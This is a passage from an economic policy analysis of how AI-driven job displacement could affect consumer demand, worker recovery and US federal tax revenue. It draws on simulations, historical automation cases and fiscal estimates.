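The model also rests on the optimistic assumptions that AI never takes over the jobs displaced workers are training for and that the training leads to work. The record of past programmes only partly supports the second assumption.

Levy Yeyati then calculates how large AI's productivity gain must be to justify the faster path. Total market output is higher on that path only if AI eventually raises labour productivity by at least 12 percent. Counting the value of free time to people who stop working lowers the threshold to 7.2 percent, but a finance ministry should use the higher figure because it can't tax free time. The OECD estimates that Levy Yeyati uses for comparison imply gains of about 4 to 9 percent over ten years. The thresholds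 depend heavily on how much work AI takes over. If the share is 25 percent instead of 35, the 7.2 percent threshold falls to 3.8 percent.

Employers have little reason to slow layoffs on their own, because the costs to workers don't appear in company accounts. One more layoff at the slow economy's peak costs the displaced worker the equivalent of 1.2 years of average earnings, and costs the others in the queue for jobs a combined 1.3 years. If the company waited five years, the cost to the others would fall to about half a year.

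### Why cheaper AI might displace fewer people

In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI displaces fewer people as it gets cheaper. The market has 300 people and 25 firms, and AI systems apply for the same jobs as the people. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who is good enough, and they replace an employee with AI when the saving in wages covers the cost of firing. Buying software to fill a position counts as hiring an AI.

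| AI's cost relative to a human wage | Positions at all firms (250 without AI) | People dismissed | Rise in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 312 | 22 | 4.1 points |
| 80% | 297 | 22 | 7.0 points |
| 90% | 290 | 0 | 7.5 points |
| 100% | 277 | 0 | 9.2 points |

Cheap AI lowers firms' costs, so they expand, and people get some of the new positions. When AI costs as much as a person, firms expand less and lay nobody off, but AI still fills many of the openings because an AI system applies to several firms in every period, while a person typically finds one opening at a time. All the displacement at that price comes from people not being hired, so a law against layoffs would not prevent any of it.

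How much unemployment rises depends heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall. If AI costs 70 percent of the human wage, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when demand responds weakly and by only 0.3 points when it responds very strongly. If firms can't add positions at all, unemployment rises by almost 24 points.

Fofanah presents the results as an illustration of a mechanism and warns against applying the numbers to real markets. In the model, wages are fixed, so people can't compete by accepting less, and unemployment after AI arrives is about 32 percent, eight times the current US rate. Fofanah ran each version 30 times and reports narrow margins of error, but these measure only chance differences between runs, not how closely the model resembles an actual economy. The result at equal prices also depends on AI reaching openings first. A real employer who wouldn't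 save money by using AI might wait a week for a human candidate.

Fofanah also tested no AI price below 70 percent of a human wage, and many AI services may cost far less than that. The simulation is a good reason not to assume that job losses rise steadily as AI prices fall, but its numbers should not be used in budget forecasts.

### Telephone operators and factory towns

Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T replaced most local operators with mechanical switches in more than half of its network. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young American women. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares smaller cities that adopted the switches at different times with cities that had not adopted them by 1940. When a city adopted the switches, the number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent almost at once, which eliminated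 about 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women.

The next generation seems to have coped well. Young women who entered the labour market after the change were about as likely to work as before, and more of them worked in secretarial and restaurant jobs. Much of the secretarial growth was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which fits the idea that new tasks emerged. But the estimate of the change in employment is imprecise, and its 95 percent confidence interval includes a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs itself.

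The existing operators did worse. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than similar operators in cities that had not switched. Operators of all ages who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation than their counterparts in those cities. Feigenbaum and Gross also find that new jobs made up for less of the loss when demand for workers was already weak, as during the Great Depression.

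AI could affect many occupations at once, including secretarial work. The operators' case shows that a labour market can absorb the sudden loss of one occupation, but it is much weaker evidence that one can absorb the loss of several, when the jobs people would normally move into are also disappearing.

The China shock was larger and hit whole towns. Autor and colleagues followed US workers and local areas until 2019, comparing areas by how exposed their industries were to Chinese competition. By 2019, an area one standard deviation more exposed had lost additional manufacturing jobs equal to 1.4 percent of its original working-age population but gained other jobs equal to 3.5 percent. The recovery took more than ten years, and most of it came after 2014.

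Former factory workers got few of the new jobs. Most went to young adults starting their careers and to immigrants taking their first US job, often in low-paying services. About 60 percent of the net gain was in the lowest-paid third of jobs. The share of adults in work was still about 1 percentage point lower than in less exposed areas, because the population had grown faster than the number of jobs. A finance ministry that looked only at total employment would have seen a full recovery and overestimated tax revenue.

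The factory workers were less likely than similar workers elsewhere to move to another area. Their employment rate fell by about 1 percentage point by 2010 and had mostly caught up by 2019, but they were less likely to hold well-paid jobs. Only workers who had been in the top third of earners almost fully regained their employment rate.

Autor and colleagues suggest that public money may have paid for part of the recovery. In their explanation, which they do not test, factory workers aged and retired where they lived, drawing Social Security pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and this spending supported local health-care jobs. If they are right, the government was funding some of the jobs it then taxed, so the budget gained less from the recovery than the number of jobs suggests.

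In both episodes, the labor market adjusted mainly through young people starting work. The youth employment gap reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is therefore more worrying than the low unemployment rate suggests. Young people shut out of exposed occupations may be finding work in other fields, as the would-be operators did. If they are not, AI is weakening the process by which the labor market recovered from earlier shocks.

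### Who recovers after losing a job

Decades of research on layoffs have found that workers who lose a long-held job often earn less for many years, even after they find another. Technology seems to make these losses worse. Dynan and colleagues cite Braxton and Taska (2023), who attribute nearly half of the average fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lack the skills for the new jobs in their occupation often move to a lower-paying occupation. Dynan and colleagues also cite Mei and Rindels (2026), who find larger long-term losses among people displaced by technology than among those who lost their jobs for other reasons.

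Losing a job can also damage health. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), cited in the same review, found much higher death rates among long-serving male workers in the year after they lost their jobs, and part of the increase remained 20 years later. A study of plant closures in Austria found only small effects on mental health and almost none on total health spending. This suggests that extra health costs need not be a large budget item, though Austria has more extensive public health and welfare systems than the United States.

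Age is the most consistent predictor of how displaced workers fare. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews evidence that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 are 16 percentage points less likely to find another job than those aged 35 to 44. Savings let people search for longer without cutting their spending sharply, but don't reliably lead to better pay. People in large cities tend to lose less because more employers there can use their skills. The evidence on education is mixed. One US study found that graduates lost 20 percent of their wages after displacement and high-school dropouts only 3 percent, while a Swedish study found smaller losses among the better educated.

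Manning and Aguirre combine age, savings, local job density and the transferability of skills into an index of workers' capacity to adapt to job loss. It covers 356 occupations, which employ 96 percent of US workers. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are highly exposed and have low capacity to adapt. Most of them do clerical or administrative work.

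Clerical workers are more likely to need public support for a long time, but managers and professionals pay far more tax, so even a modest pay cut among them costs the government a lot. The index may also overstate how easily professionals could find other work if they lost their jobs, because it is based partly on how similar their skills are to those used in other occupations. An accountant's skills transfer well to financial analysis, but AI may be able to do that work too, and thousands of other accountants would be applying for the same jobs.

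### How much of the lost pay returns

To estimate lost tax, a ministry needs to know how many displaced workers return to work and how much of their old pay they recover. In the survey that Levy Yeyati uses, people who had found new jobs earned about 5 percent less than in their old ones, after inflation, if they were aged 20 to 34, 8 percent less if they were 35 to 54, and 26 percent less if they were 55 to 67. Weighted by the ages of displaced workers, the average pay cut is about 11 percent.

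If 8 percent of displaced workers leave the workforce for good and the rest return at 11 percent lower pay, the group recovers about 82 percent of its original pay. If 26 percent leave, it recovers about 66 percent. Both figures are somewhat high because they exclude the months without a wage and the raises people would have received in their old jobs. They also depend on AI not pushing down pay in the new jobs.

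The 10 percent stress test displaces 1 percent of the workforce a year if the losses are spread evenly over ten years. That is well within the capacity Levy Yeyati assumes, so the 82 percent figure is a reasonable starting point. In the recession case from the previous section, displacement would reach 2.5 percent a year, close to the full capacity. The 66 percent figure is a sensible test for that case, although Levy Yeyati derived the exit rate behind it from much faster displacement.

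## Whether consumer spending holds up when wages are lost

If many companies replace staff with AI at the same time, their former employees buy less, and companies that have never used AI may have to cut jobs too. A budget forecast based only on the workers replaced by AI would omit these further job losses. Investors began to discuss this possibility widely in February 2026, after Citrini Research published a hypothetical account of an AI-driven economic crisis in 2028. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) lists a collapse in consumer demand among the outcomes that worried them.

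The income a laid-off worker loses goes to other people, though. In the first section's example, $30,000 of the worker's $100,000 cost goes to the AI supplier and the other $70,000 to the company's owners or customers. Total spending falls only if the people who gain spend less of the money than the worker did. Shareholders probably would spend less of it, because they tend to be rich and to save more of any extra income.

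### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry of identical firms that each decide what share of their jobs to automate. A firm that automates a job keeps the whole cost saving. The displaced worker then buys less, but because the firms share the industry's sales equally, the firm loses only its own share of that spending and its rivals lose the rest. The rivals' lost sales are a demand externality.

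Let s be the yearly saving from automating a job (the wage w minus the cost of AI), and N the number of firms. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's product, and new jobs or benefits replace a share η of lost pay. The spending lost per automated job is then:

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

Firms automate too much, from their own joint point of view, if s > ℓ ÷ N. Each firm compares the saving with its own share of the lost spending, while the firms as a group lose all of ℓ. If k measures how quickly automation gets harder as a firm works through its jobs, the shares of jobs automated are:

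each firm's choice = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

best rate for all firms jointly = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

gap = ℓ × (1 − 1 ÷ N) ÷ k

Suppose the wage is $100,000, AI costs $30,000, workers spend half their income on the industry's product, and they recover 30 percent of lost pay. Replacing a worker then saves the firm $70,000 and reduces spending on the industry's product by $35,000. Suppose also that the cost of fitting AI into the business rises from nothing for the easiest job to $100,000 for the hardest.

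| | Lost sales each firm counts per job | Jobs automated | Change in profit per original job | Change in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint best for the firms | $35,000 | 35% | +$6,125 | −25% |
| Two firms | $17,500 | 52.5% | +$4,594 | −37% |
| Ten firms | $3,500 | 66.5% | +$1,164 | −47% |

The gap widens with more competitors because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss its layoffs cause. With ten firms, competition wipes out about four-fifths of the profit they could have made by limiting layoffs together. Even a firm that understands the problem doesn't gain by holding back alone. It still loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it gives up the savings from its own.

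In this example the firms still earn more than they did before AI, but they would earn less if AI were only a little cheaper than people. If AI cost $70,000, the firms would do best as a group by automating no jobs. Ten competing firms would still automate 26.5 percent of jobs, and each would lose about $4,800 a year per original job.

### Six remedies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies against this gap. Here is what each would do in the ten-firm example:

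| Policy | Jobs automated | Joint best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 points |
| Retraining that raises recovered pay from 30% to 82% | 69.1% | 61% | 8.1 points |
| Universal basic income (UBI) | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 points |
| Capital income tax | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 points |
| Workers receive all profits | 63.6% | 35% | 28.6 points |
| Five of the ten firms agree to hold back | 52.5% in those five | 35% | 17.5 points in those five |
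| Automation tax of $31,500 per job | 35% | 35% | None |

A capital income tax doesn't change a firm's decision to automate, because it takes the same fraction of profit whatever the firm does. If automating one more job adds $1,000 to profit, a 25 percent tax leaves the firm $750, so it still automates the job. A UBI doesn't affect the decision either, because it raises every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates. But payments that go only to displaced workers narrow the gap, because they replace lost pay.

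With retraining, firms automate slightly more, but displaced workers keep spending, so the higher rate of automation does less harm. Profit-sharing has little effect even at 100 percent, and no firm would choose it. An agreement among firms to limit automation is unstable because each firm gains by breaking it and the others can't easily see how much that firm has automated.

The automation tax works because it charges a firm for the sales it takes from its rivals:

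tax per automated job = ℓ × (1 − 1 ÷ N)

The tax would be $17,500 a year with two firms and $31,500 with ten. If the government spent the money on retraining that worked, displaced workers would lose less pay and the tax would fall. If they ended up better paid than before, the formula would give a subsidy instead. More capable AI would require a higher rate, because firms would also automate to take customers from one another, and those gains cancel out when all firms automate.

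Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that a tax authority could measure automation from payroll records, purchases and audits. They also warn that a tax in one country could push automation abroad. Jobs that a company never fills pose another difficulty. A new company that has used AI from its first day has no former staff to count, and taxing only companies that once employed people would give the new company an advantage.

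### How far the assumptions hold

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's product. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and find that the externality disappears if owners spend at least ℓ ÷ s of their profits on the product. They doubt that owners would spend enough, but this depends heavily on how much of their pay displaced workers recover.

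Assuming that workers spend half their income on the product greatly overstates the share for one industry and understates it for the whole economy. The next table covers the whole economy, so it raises the share to 90 percent. It also uses the recovery rates of 82 and 66 percent from the previous section.

| Lost pay recovered | Spending lost per automated job | Share of profits owners would have to spend |
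|---|---|---|
| 30% | $63,000 | 90% |
| 66% | $30,600 | 44% |
| 82% | $16,200 | 23% |

To keep consumer spending up, owners would have to spend a fairly modest share of their profits if displacement is gradual, but nearly half if it is fast. That share would be lower if displaced workers received unemployment benefits and higher if they went months without any wage.

Wages could also fall until automation no longer saved employers money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that this would protect jobs only by making workers poorer, which would also cut spending.

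A bigger weakness is how the model treats prices. In its basic version, firms always produce and sell the same quantity, so weaker demand only lowers the price. Layoffs reduce profits and wages, but not the amount people consume. The jointly best rate of automation is also the rate a cartel would choose, and it ignores the benefit to customers of lower prices. The model is therefore much better evidence that competition can reduce the profits from AI than that mass layoffs would cause a slump.

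### Lower prices

Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, replied to Citrini that cheaper production either lowers prices, which raises the buying power of everyone's income, or raises profits, which companies can invest. Lower prices do more for consumer spending. In a worked example, *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (Imas, 2026) assumes that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. If the $70,000 saving goes to customers who are mostly workers, they spend $63,000 of it. If it goes to owners, they spend $14,000. The next section covers how these price cuts also reduce taxable profit.

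Citadel Securities also argues that output cannot rise while demand collapses, because national accounts record every sale as somebody's spending. That is true of measured output, but AI can raise an economy's productive capacity while weak demand holds down what it actually produces, and the accounts still balance.

Lower prices also help displaced workers less than other people. Suppose a worker takes the average 11 percent pay cut, and goods and services that AI makes cheaper account for a fifth of her spending. Their prices would have to fall by 55 percent to make up her loss. Those lower prices would not directly reduce her rent. People also may not want much more of what gets cheaper. Imas cites lighting, whose real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s without a matching rise in use.

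If prices and wages fall across the economy, debts become harder to repay. A worker who earns $50,000 and pays $15,000 a year on a mortgage spends 30 percent of her pay on it. If her pay falls by 10 percent along with prices, the mortgage takes 33 percent, and she has to cut other spending or default. The lender gains from the fall in prices but is unlikely to increase spending by as much as she cuts hers. This danger comes from a general fall in prices, so cheaper software alone would not cause it.

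### Data centres as demand

Companies that build data centres pay builders, electricians and equipment makers, and that spending supports demand just as household spending does. Citadel Securities put AI investment at $650 billion in February 2026, or 2 percent of GDP. US wages are about 42 percent of GDP, so the 10 percent stress test would remove wages worth 4.2 percent of GDP if nobody found other work. The loss would be 1.4 percent of GDP if the displaced workers recovered 66 percent of their pay, and 0.8 percent if they recovered 82 percent. AI investment, at its current 2 percent of GDP, is larger than either of these two smaller losses.

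Demand in the United States is strong. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4 percent, according to the official statistics agency's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (BEA, 2026). In the first estimate, consumer spending grew at a rate of 3.8 percent and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 percent, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. But consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, stalled in September, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*.

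Some of the investment supports jobs in other countries, because US companies import many of the chips. Some of it also replaces other building. Rainey attributes a 3.3 percent fall in housing investment to competition from data centres. The larger problem is that investment can offset lost wages only while it stays high, and the lost wages could be permanent. Companies may cut back once they have the computing power they want, or if investors lose confidence.

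Dynan and colleagues note that people may also spend more as soon as expected AI profits raise the value of their shares. The effect per dollar is probably small. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) assume, in line with earlier research, that rich owners spend only about 1 cent a year from each extra dollar of wealth.

### What interest rate cuts can do

Fornaro and Wolf model an economy in which AI raises the capital share of income from 40 to 43 percent. Workers spend everything they earn, so total income depends on how much owners spend on consumption and investment. Output starts at 100 and owners' spending at 40. If the central bank keeps the interest rate after inflation unchanged, owners still spend 40. That 40 must now equal 43 percent of income, so output falls by 7 percent, to 93. Unemployment rises even though AI has made the economy more productive.

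If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, output eventually rises by about 10 percent. Investment leads the boom, and workers consume less at first but more later. Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump, since the same technology can produce either result. But in their model, AI could cause a slump without replacing nearly all workers if interest rates stayed too high. Citadel Securities includes the replacement of nearly all workers among its conditions for a lasting fall in demand.

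Keeping everyone employed may cause inflation early on. Automation reduces the demand for workers, so employers will keep them all only at lower real pay. Employers rarely cut dollar wages, so real pay would have to fall through higher prices. Fornaro and Wolf therefore expect an unusual mix of fast productivity growth, weak hiring and high inflation at first. They suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which would reduce employers' costs and support workers' spending but would cost the government money.

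The US economy in late 2026 partly fits that description, because productivity is growing strongly, hiring is weak and prices are rising faster than pay. But unemployment is low, inflation has been above target for nearly six years, and fuel prices have soared during a war with Iran. Levin argues that AI is adding to inflation now, and that any downward effect on prices is uncertain and would come only in the long run (*Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, 2026). In September, the Federal Reserve raised rates for the first time in more than three years (CBS News, *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation*, 2026).

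Rate cuts may also be the wrong tool for some AI unemployment. Cook (2026), a Federal Reserve governor, warned in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* that unemployment could rise during a productivity boom without any shortage of demand. Lower rates would then add to inflation without getting a displaced bookkeeper rehired. She thought education and workforce policy might do more.

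Later, the danger is that rates cannot fall far enough. The Federal Reserve's rate was between 3.75 and 4 percent in October (Warsh 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*), so it could cut by nearly 4 points before reaching zero. At a rate of zero, borrowers repay 2 percent less in real terms than they borrowed if inflation is 2 percent a year, but 2 percent more if prices fall by 2 percent a year. Falling prices therefore make rate cuts weaker just when the economy needs them. Fornaro and Wolf find a long slump in this second phase, but they start from a real rate of about 0.5 percent and don't let it go below zero. A central bank that keeps inflation at 2 percent has more room to cut, because it can push the real rate below zero.

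### A temporary or a permanent shortfall

Imas asks what it would take for weak demand to shrink an economy permanently. In a worked example, households spend 38 regardless of income, plus 90 percent of wages and 20 percent of owners' income. When labour receives 60 percent of income, output is 100. AI then cuts labour's share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. The lower prices raise the fixed part of spending only to 40, and output falls to 52.

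Imas considers this outcome unlikely, partly because the labour share would have to fall so far. The example is less reassuring than the essay suggests, because once fixed spending is 40, output drops below 100 as soon as the labour share is below 57 percent. The stronger objections are that the example has no investment, the rich never find new things to buy, and the government does nothing. Imas also considers a version with investment, which would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to prevent a slump after the same collapse in wages. Such a rise is implausible, but it is also implausible that a government would leave taxes and benefits unchanged while wages almost disappeared.

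Too little saving could also do lasting damage. Imas describes a model by Benzell and colleagues in which young people save out of their wages. Automation pushes wages down by 25 percent, so saving falls and the capital stock shrinks by 65 percent. National income first rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point. With a higher saving rate, automation leaves people permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have time to respond.

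The case for a temporary shortfall is stronger, because it requires only that jobs and investment fall faster than displaced workers find new work. Finding a new job takes them months or years, while companies can stop building data centres within a few quarters. If half of the job losses in the stress test came in a two-year recession and none of those workers had yet found a job, lost wages would equal about 2 percent of GDP. If AI investment halved at the same time, demand would fall by up to another 1 percent of GDP, minus whatever part of the lost investment had been spent on imports.

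A finance ministry doesn't need to assume in its main forecast that spending will collapse permanently. In the recession test, it should model an initial fall in demand of about 3 percent of GDP. Benefits, rate cuts and spending by the people who gained from AI would then reduce that fall, while further layoffs caused by the lower demand would deepen it.

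## How much tax is lost when AI takes over paid work

A government can lose revenue even if consumer spending holds up, because most governments take a smaller share of profits than of wages. To estimate the loss, an analyst needs to know whose jobs go, how much tax those workers and their employers paid, who now receives the money that used to be their pay, and how much tax the new recipients owe on it:

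tax lost = former pay × (tax rate on pay − share of pay that becomes profit × tax rate on profit)

The estimates below cover US federal taxes and leave out any extra revenue from faster growth.

### What the government collects on profits

Dynan and colleagues estimate that the federal tax rate on AI's capital income is about 15 percent. They start with separate rates for the normal return and for profit above it, because the US taxes the two very differently.

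The calculation uses a 10 percent tax rate for the normal return. This is a rough average of CBO's estimates for new investment, which are about 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for buildings and other structures. An average of 10 percent implies that nearly three-quarters of the investment goes into equipment. If AI companies spend a larger share on equipment such as servers, the true rate is lower.

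Equipment carries so little tax because a company can deduct the full price at once. Suppose it buys a $100,000 server that brings in $105,000 a year later. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, the deduction saves $21,000, so the server costs the company $79,000 after tax. A year later the company pays $22,050 in tax on the $105,000 and keeps $82,950. That is 5 percent more than $79,000, the same return it would have earned with no corporate tax. The $22,050 the government collects is the $21,000 it gave up a year earlier plus 5 percent interest.

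Tax experts disagree about whether this favours machines over people. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP 2026) points out that a company can deduct a $500,000 machine immediately but deducts the same amount of wages over ten years. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally supports lower taxes on investment, argues that the law now treats short-lived equipment like wages and still penalises most longer-lived assets. On timing, the Tax Foundation has the better argument, because the company deducts both costs when it pays them. But the government collects income and payroll tax on the wages and almost nothing on the server's normal return.

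Profit above the normal return bears much more tax. The company pays 21 percent, and its shareholders then pay tax on what is left. Dynan and colleagues assume that shareholders pay 9 percent, about a third of the average federal tax rate for the richest fifth of households. The rate is low because shareholders owe nothing on a rise in share prices until they sell. If they die first, nobody ever pays income tax on the gain up to that point, a rule that ITEP also highlights. The combined rate is:

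1 − (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 0.21) = 28 percent

On $100 of profit, the company pays $21 and the shareholders pay about $7 of the remaining $79.

Dynan and colleagues assume that half of AI's capital income will be normal returns on new investment and half will come from existing assets and above-normal profits. They therefore average the 10 and 28 percent tax rates to get 19 percent, then cut this to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion. The even split and the cut for evasion are both judgements, but 15 percent is close to the 13 percent of domestic profits that corporate tax alone raised in 2025.

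### Moving $100,000 from wages to profit

The richest fifth of households paid an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax in 2022, according to CBO figures that Dynan and colleagues use. If an employer stops paying someone $100,000 and the whole amount becomes profit, the government loses $25,900 in tax on the salary and collects $15,000 in tax on the profit, for a net loss of $10,900.

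The 25.9 percent is an average across all kinds of income, but it is close to the tax rate on a single, childless worker who costs an employer $100,000. Under the 2026 tax brackets, that worker generates about $14,200 in payroll tax and $11,600 in income tax, or 25.8 percent of that cost. The first section's $35,100 was higher because it included taxes below the national level and was an average for OECD countries, many of which tax wages more heavily.

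The result is very sensitive to small changes in the assumptions about profit. Each row below changes one assumption and, unless noted, keeps the same proportional cut for evasion.

| Where the $100,000 goes | Tax rate on it | Tax lost |
|---|---|---|
| Half normal return, half above it (Dynan and colleagues) | 15% | $10,900 |
| The same, with no tax evasion | 19% | $6,900 |
| All above the normal return | 22% | $3,800 |
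| All normal return | 8% | $18,000 |
| Shareholders who pay no tax | 12% | $13,700 |
| Customers, through lower prices | 0% | $25,900 |

Federal revenue would therefore fall less if a few dominant AI companies earned very large profits than if many companies barely covered their costs. This comparison covers only tax, and customers would pay for those profits through higher prices.

Pension funds pay no tax on dividends or on gains from selling shares. When they own the company, the government collects the 21 percent corporate tax but not the further 7 percent. Retirees do pay income tax on most pensions, so the government collects some tax decades later. Even taxable shareholders may not sell for years, which delays the tax on their gains. A forecast for next year's budget should count the corporate tax but very little of the tax on capital gains.

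The most tax is lost when competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers. Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* warns that gains in the form of lower prices or free services escape tax entirely. That is nearly true for the US federal government but overstated for countries with a VAT. Lower prices reduce some public costs, though not interest on existing debt. The government pays less for what it buys, and Social Security pensions already being paid rise more slowly because they are tied to consumer prices.

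The pay that displaced workers used to earn can also go to other workers. A law firm that replaces its paralegals with AI might pay its remaining lawyers more, and tax revenue could then rise. CBO's average tax rate for all households is 20.6 percent, so moving $100,000 of income from an average household to one in the top fifth raises about $5,300 in additional tax. Most of the gain comes from income tax, which takes a larger share from high earners. Payroll tax offsets part of the gain because Social Security tax doesn't apply to earnings above a maximum.

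Dynan and colleagues apply their 15 percent only to the extra income that AI creates through growth. They do not estimate the tax lost when existing wages turn into profit, though they suggest this loss might be small if most displaced workers are low-paid. It might not be small if those workers earn more. In their severe scenario, after the correction in the second section, about 8 percent fewer people work. If those people had earned average pay and paid tax at 25.9 percent, the omitted loss would be about 0.5 percent of GDP a year, which matters for the 30-year debt projections in the next section.

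### Why high-paid jobs matter most

The next table repeats the calculation for three single, childless workers, using 2026 federal tax rules. Tax on pay includes income tax and both the employer's and the employee's payroll tax.

| Cost to the employer | Tax on pay | Tax if it becomes profit (15%) | Tax lost | Lost per $100 of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $5,400 | $4,500 | $900 | $3 |
| $100,000 | $25,800 | $15,000 | $10,800 | $11 |
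| $400,000 | $132,800 | $60,000 | $72,800 | $18 |

The government loses about as much tax when AI replaces the $400,000 worker as when it replaces seven workers who each cost $100,000. It loses very little when AI replaces the lowest-paid worker, and might lose nothing if she had children, because tax credits for working parents can exceed the tax a low earner pays. But she is more likely to need benefits, so the effect on the whole budget would be worse than the table shows.

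Payroll taxes pay for Social Security and part of Medicare, while taxes on profits go to the general budget. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, Social Security's finances could weaken even if total federal revenue stays the same.

A pay cut for a professional can reduce tax revenue more than the complete loss of a low-paid job. If the $400,000 worker finds a new job at 11 percent lower pay, the average cut in the survey of displaced workers, the tax on her pay falls by about $16,000, three times the total tax on the $30,000 worker's pay. A forecast that counts only people who never return to work would leave out this loss.

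### RAND's four cases

Price and Suresh study the same problem for the whole federal budget. They consider four cases, based on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI suppliers charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. They examine each case under full displacement and under displacement of 10 percent of the workforce. Their estimates cover income, payroll and corporate taxes.

Price and Suresh find that federal revenue is highly vulnerable to AI replacing paid work. If AI is sold at monopoly prices, most of the replaced wages become business profits, but the tax on those profits doesn't make up for the lost tax on pay. If AI is sold at cost, it also undercuts existing companies, so the government loses corporate tax as well. They conclude that even if displaced workers find new jobs at similar pay, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to that of a recession.

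The table below gives a rough sense of scale for the 10 percent case. Its dollar amounts are illustrative and are not RAND's results.

| AI pricing | Displaced workers | Change in yearly federal revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Find no new jobs | −$95 billion |
| At cost | Find no new jobs | −$350 billion |
| Monopoly | Find new jobs | +$190 billion |
| At cost | Find new jobs | −$60 billion |

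The amounts are based on the estimate by Wenger, Price and Martineau, in the later RAND brief, that taxes on labour provide about two-thirds of federal revenue. In 2025 that was about $3.5 trillion, so a tenth of workers with average pay and average tax rates accounted for $350 billion. Total labour income was about $17 trillion, using ITIF's labour share of 57 percent and GDP of about $30 trillion. If a tenth of that income became profit, a 15 percent tax on it would raise about $255 billion. The last two rows assume that displaced workers as a group recover 82 percent of their pay, the figure for gradual displacement from the third section, and that their tax falls in proportion.

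The $190 billion gain in the table describes the years after people have returned to work, so it doesn't contradict RAND's comparison with a recession. If all 10 percent lost their jobs in the same year and each went nine months without pay, the government would lose about $260 billion of tax on their wages, or 5 percent of its revenue. Spread over ten years, the same losses would come to $26 billion a year. Price and Suresh also expect displaced households to spend less, which would hurt other businesses and reduce revenue further. The comparison with a recession therefore fits sudden displacement better than gradual displacement. The later brief forecasts that AI will displace 10 to 15 percent of working hours over 15 years, which is at most 1 percent a year if the pace is even.

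The brief also predicts that highly paid workers will be hit hardest, including lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals, and it describes the replacement of the top 10 percent of earners as a real risk to the budget. The tax loss can depend as much on which workers lose their jobs as on how many do. If the displaced tenth earned twice the average and paid tax at 25.9 percent, the yearly loss with monopoly pricing and no new jobs would rise from $95 billion to about $370 billion. With at-cost pricing, it would be nearly $890 billion, or 17 percent of all federal revenue.

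If AI displaced everyone and nobody found other work, the government would be about $1 trillion short at today's tax rates with monopoly pricing, and $3.5 trillion short with at-cost pricing. These are outer limits, not forecasts.

Price and Suresh estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the tax on labour. The rates used by Dynan and colleagues imply a somewhat larger increase. Doubling the corporate rate from 21 to 42 percent would raise the overall tax on AI's capital income only from 15 to about 23 percent, because the tax on normal returns would barely change. Matching the 25.9 percent tax on labour would take a corporate rate of about 51 percent, even if companies did nothing to avoid it.

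### Would revenue actually fall?

ITIF thinks these worries are overstated because it expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations. In its model, revenue drops below the previous year's level only if the labour share falls by about five points in a single year. Even then, growth would lift revenue back above that level a year later unless the labour share kept falling, to about 47 percent.

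The five-point threshold comes almost entirely from the growth rate. In ITIF's model, total revenue is about 17 percent of GDP, and the government loses 17 cents for every dollar of labour income that disappears. Because the two rates are the same, revenue starts to fall when the labour share drops by roughly as many points as the economy grows in percent. The model's economy grows a little over 4 percent a year, including inflation, and ITIF lowers the labour share one whole point at a time, so the threshold is five points. With 2 percent growth and no inflation, it would be about two points. If at-cost AI stopped GDP from growing in money terms, which Price and Suresh consider possible, any fall in the labour share would reduce revenue in ITIF's model.

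The 17 percent tax rate is probably too low. It implies that labour supplies only 57 percent of federal revenue, while the RAND brief puts the share at two-thirds and Brookings at three-quarters. Using either of those shares lowers the threshold to between three and four points. But ITIF also leaves out tax on the profits that replace wages, and adding a 15 percent tax on them raises the threshold to between 10 and 15 points. ITIF is therefore right that a shift from wages to profits is very unlikely to reduce revenue in dollar terms, as long as the economy keeps growing and the profits can be taxed.

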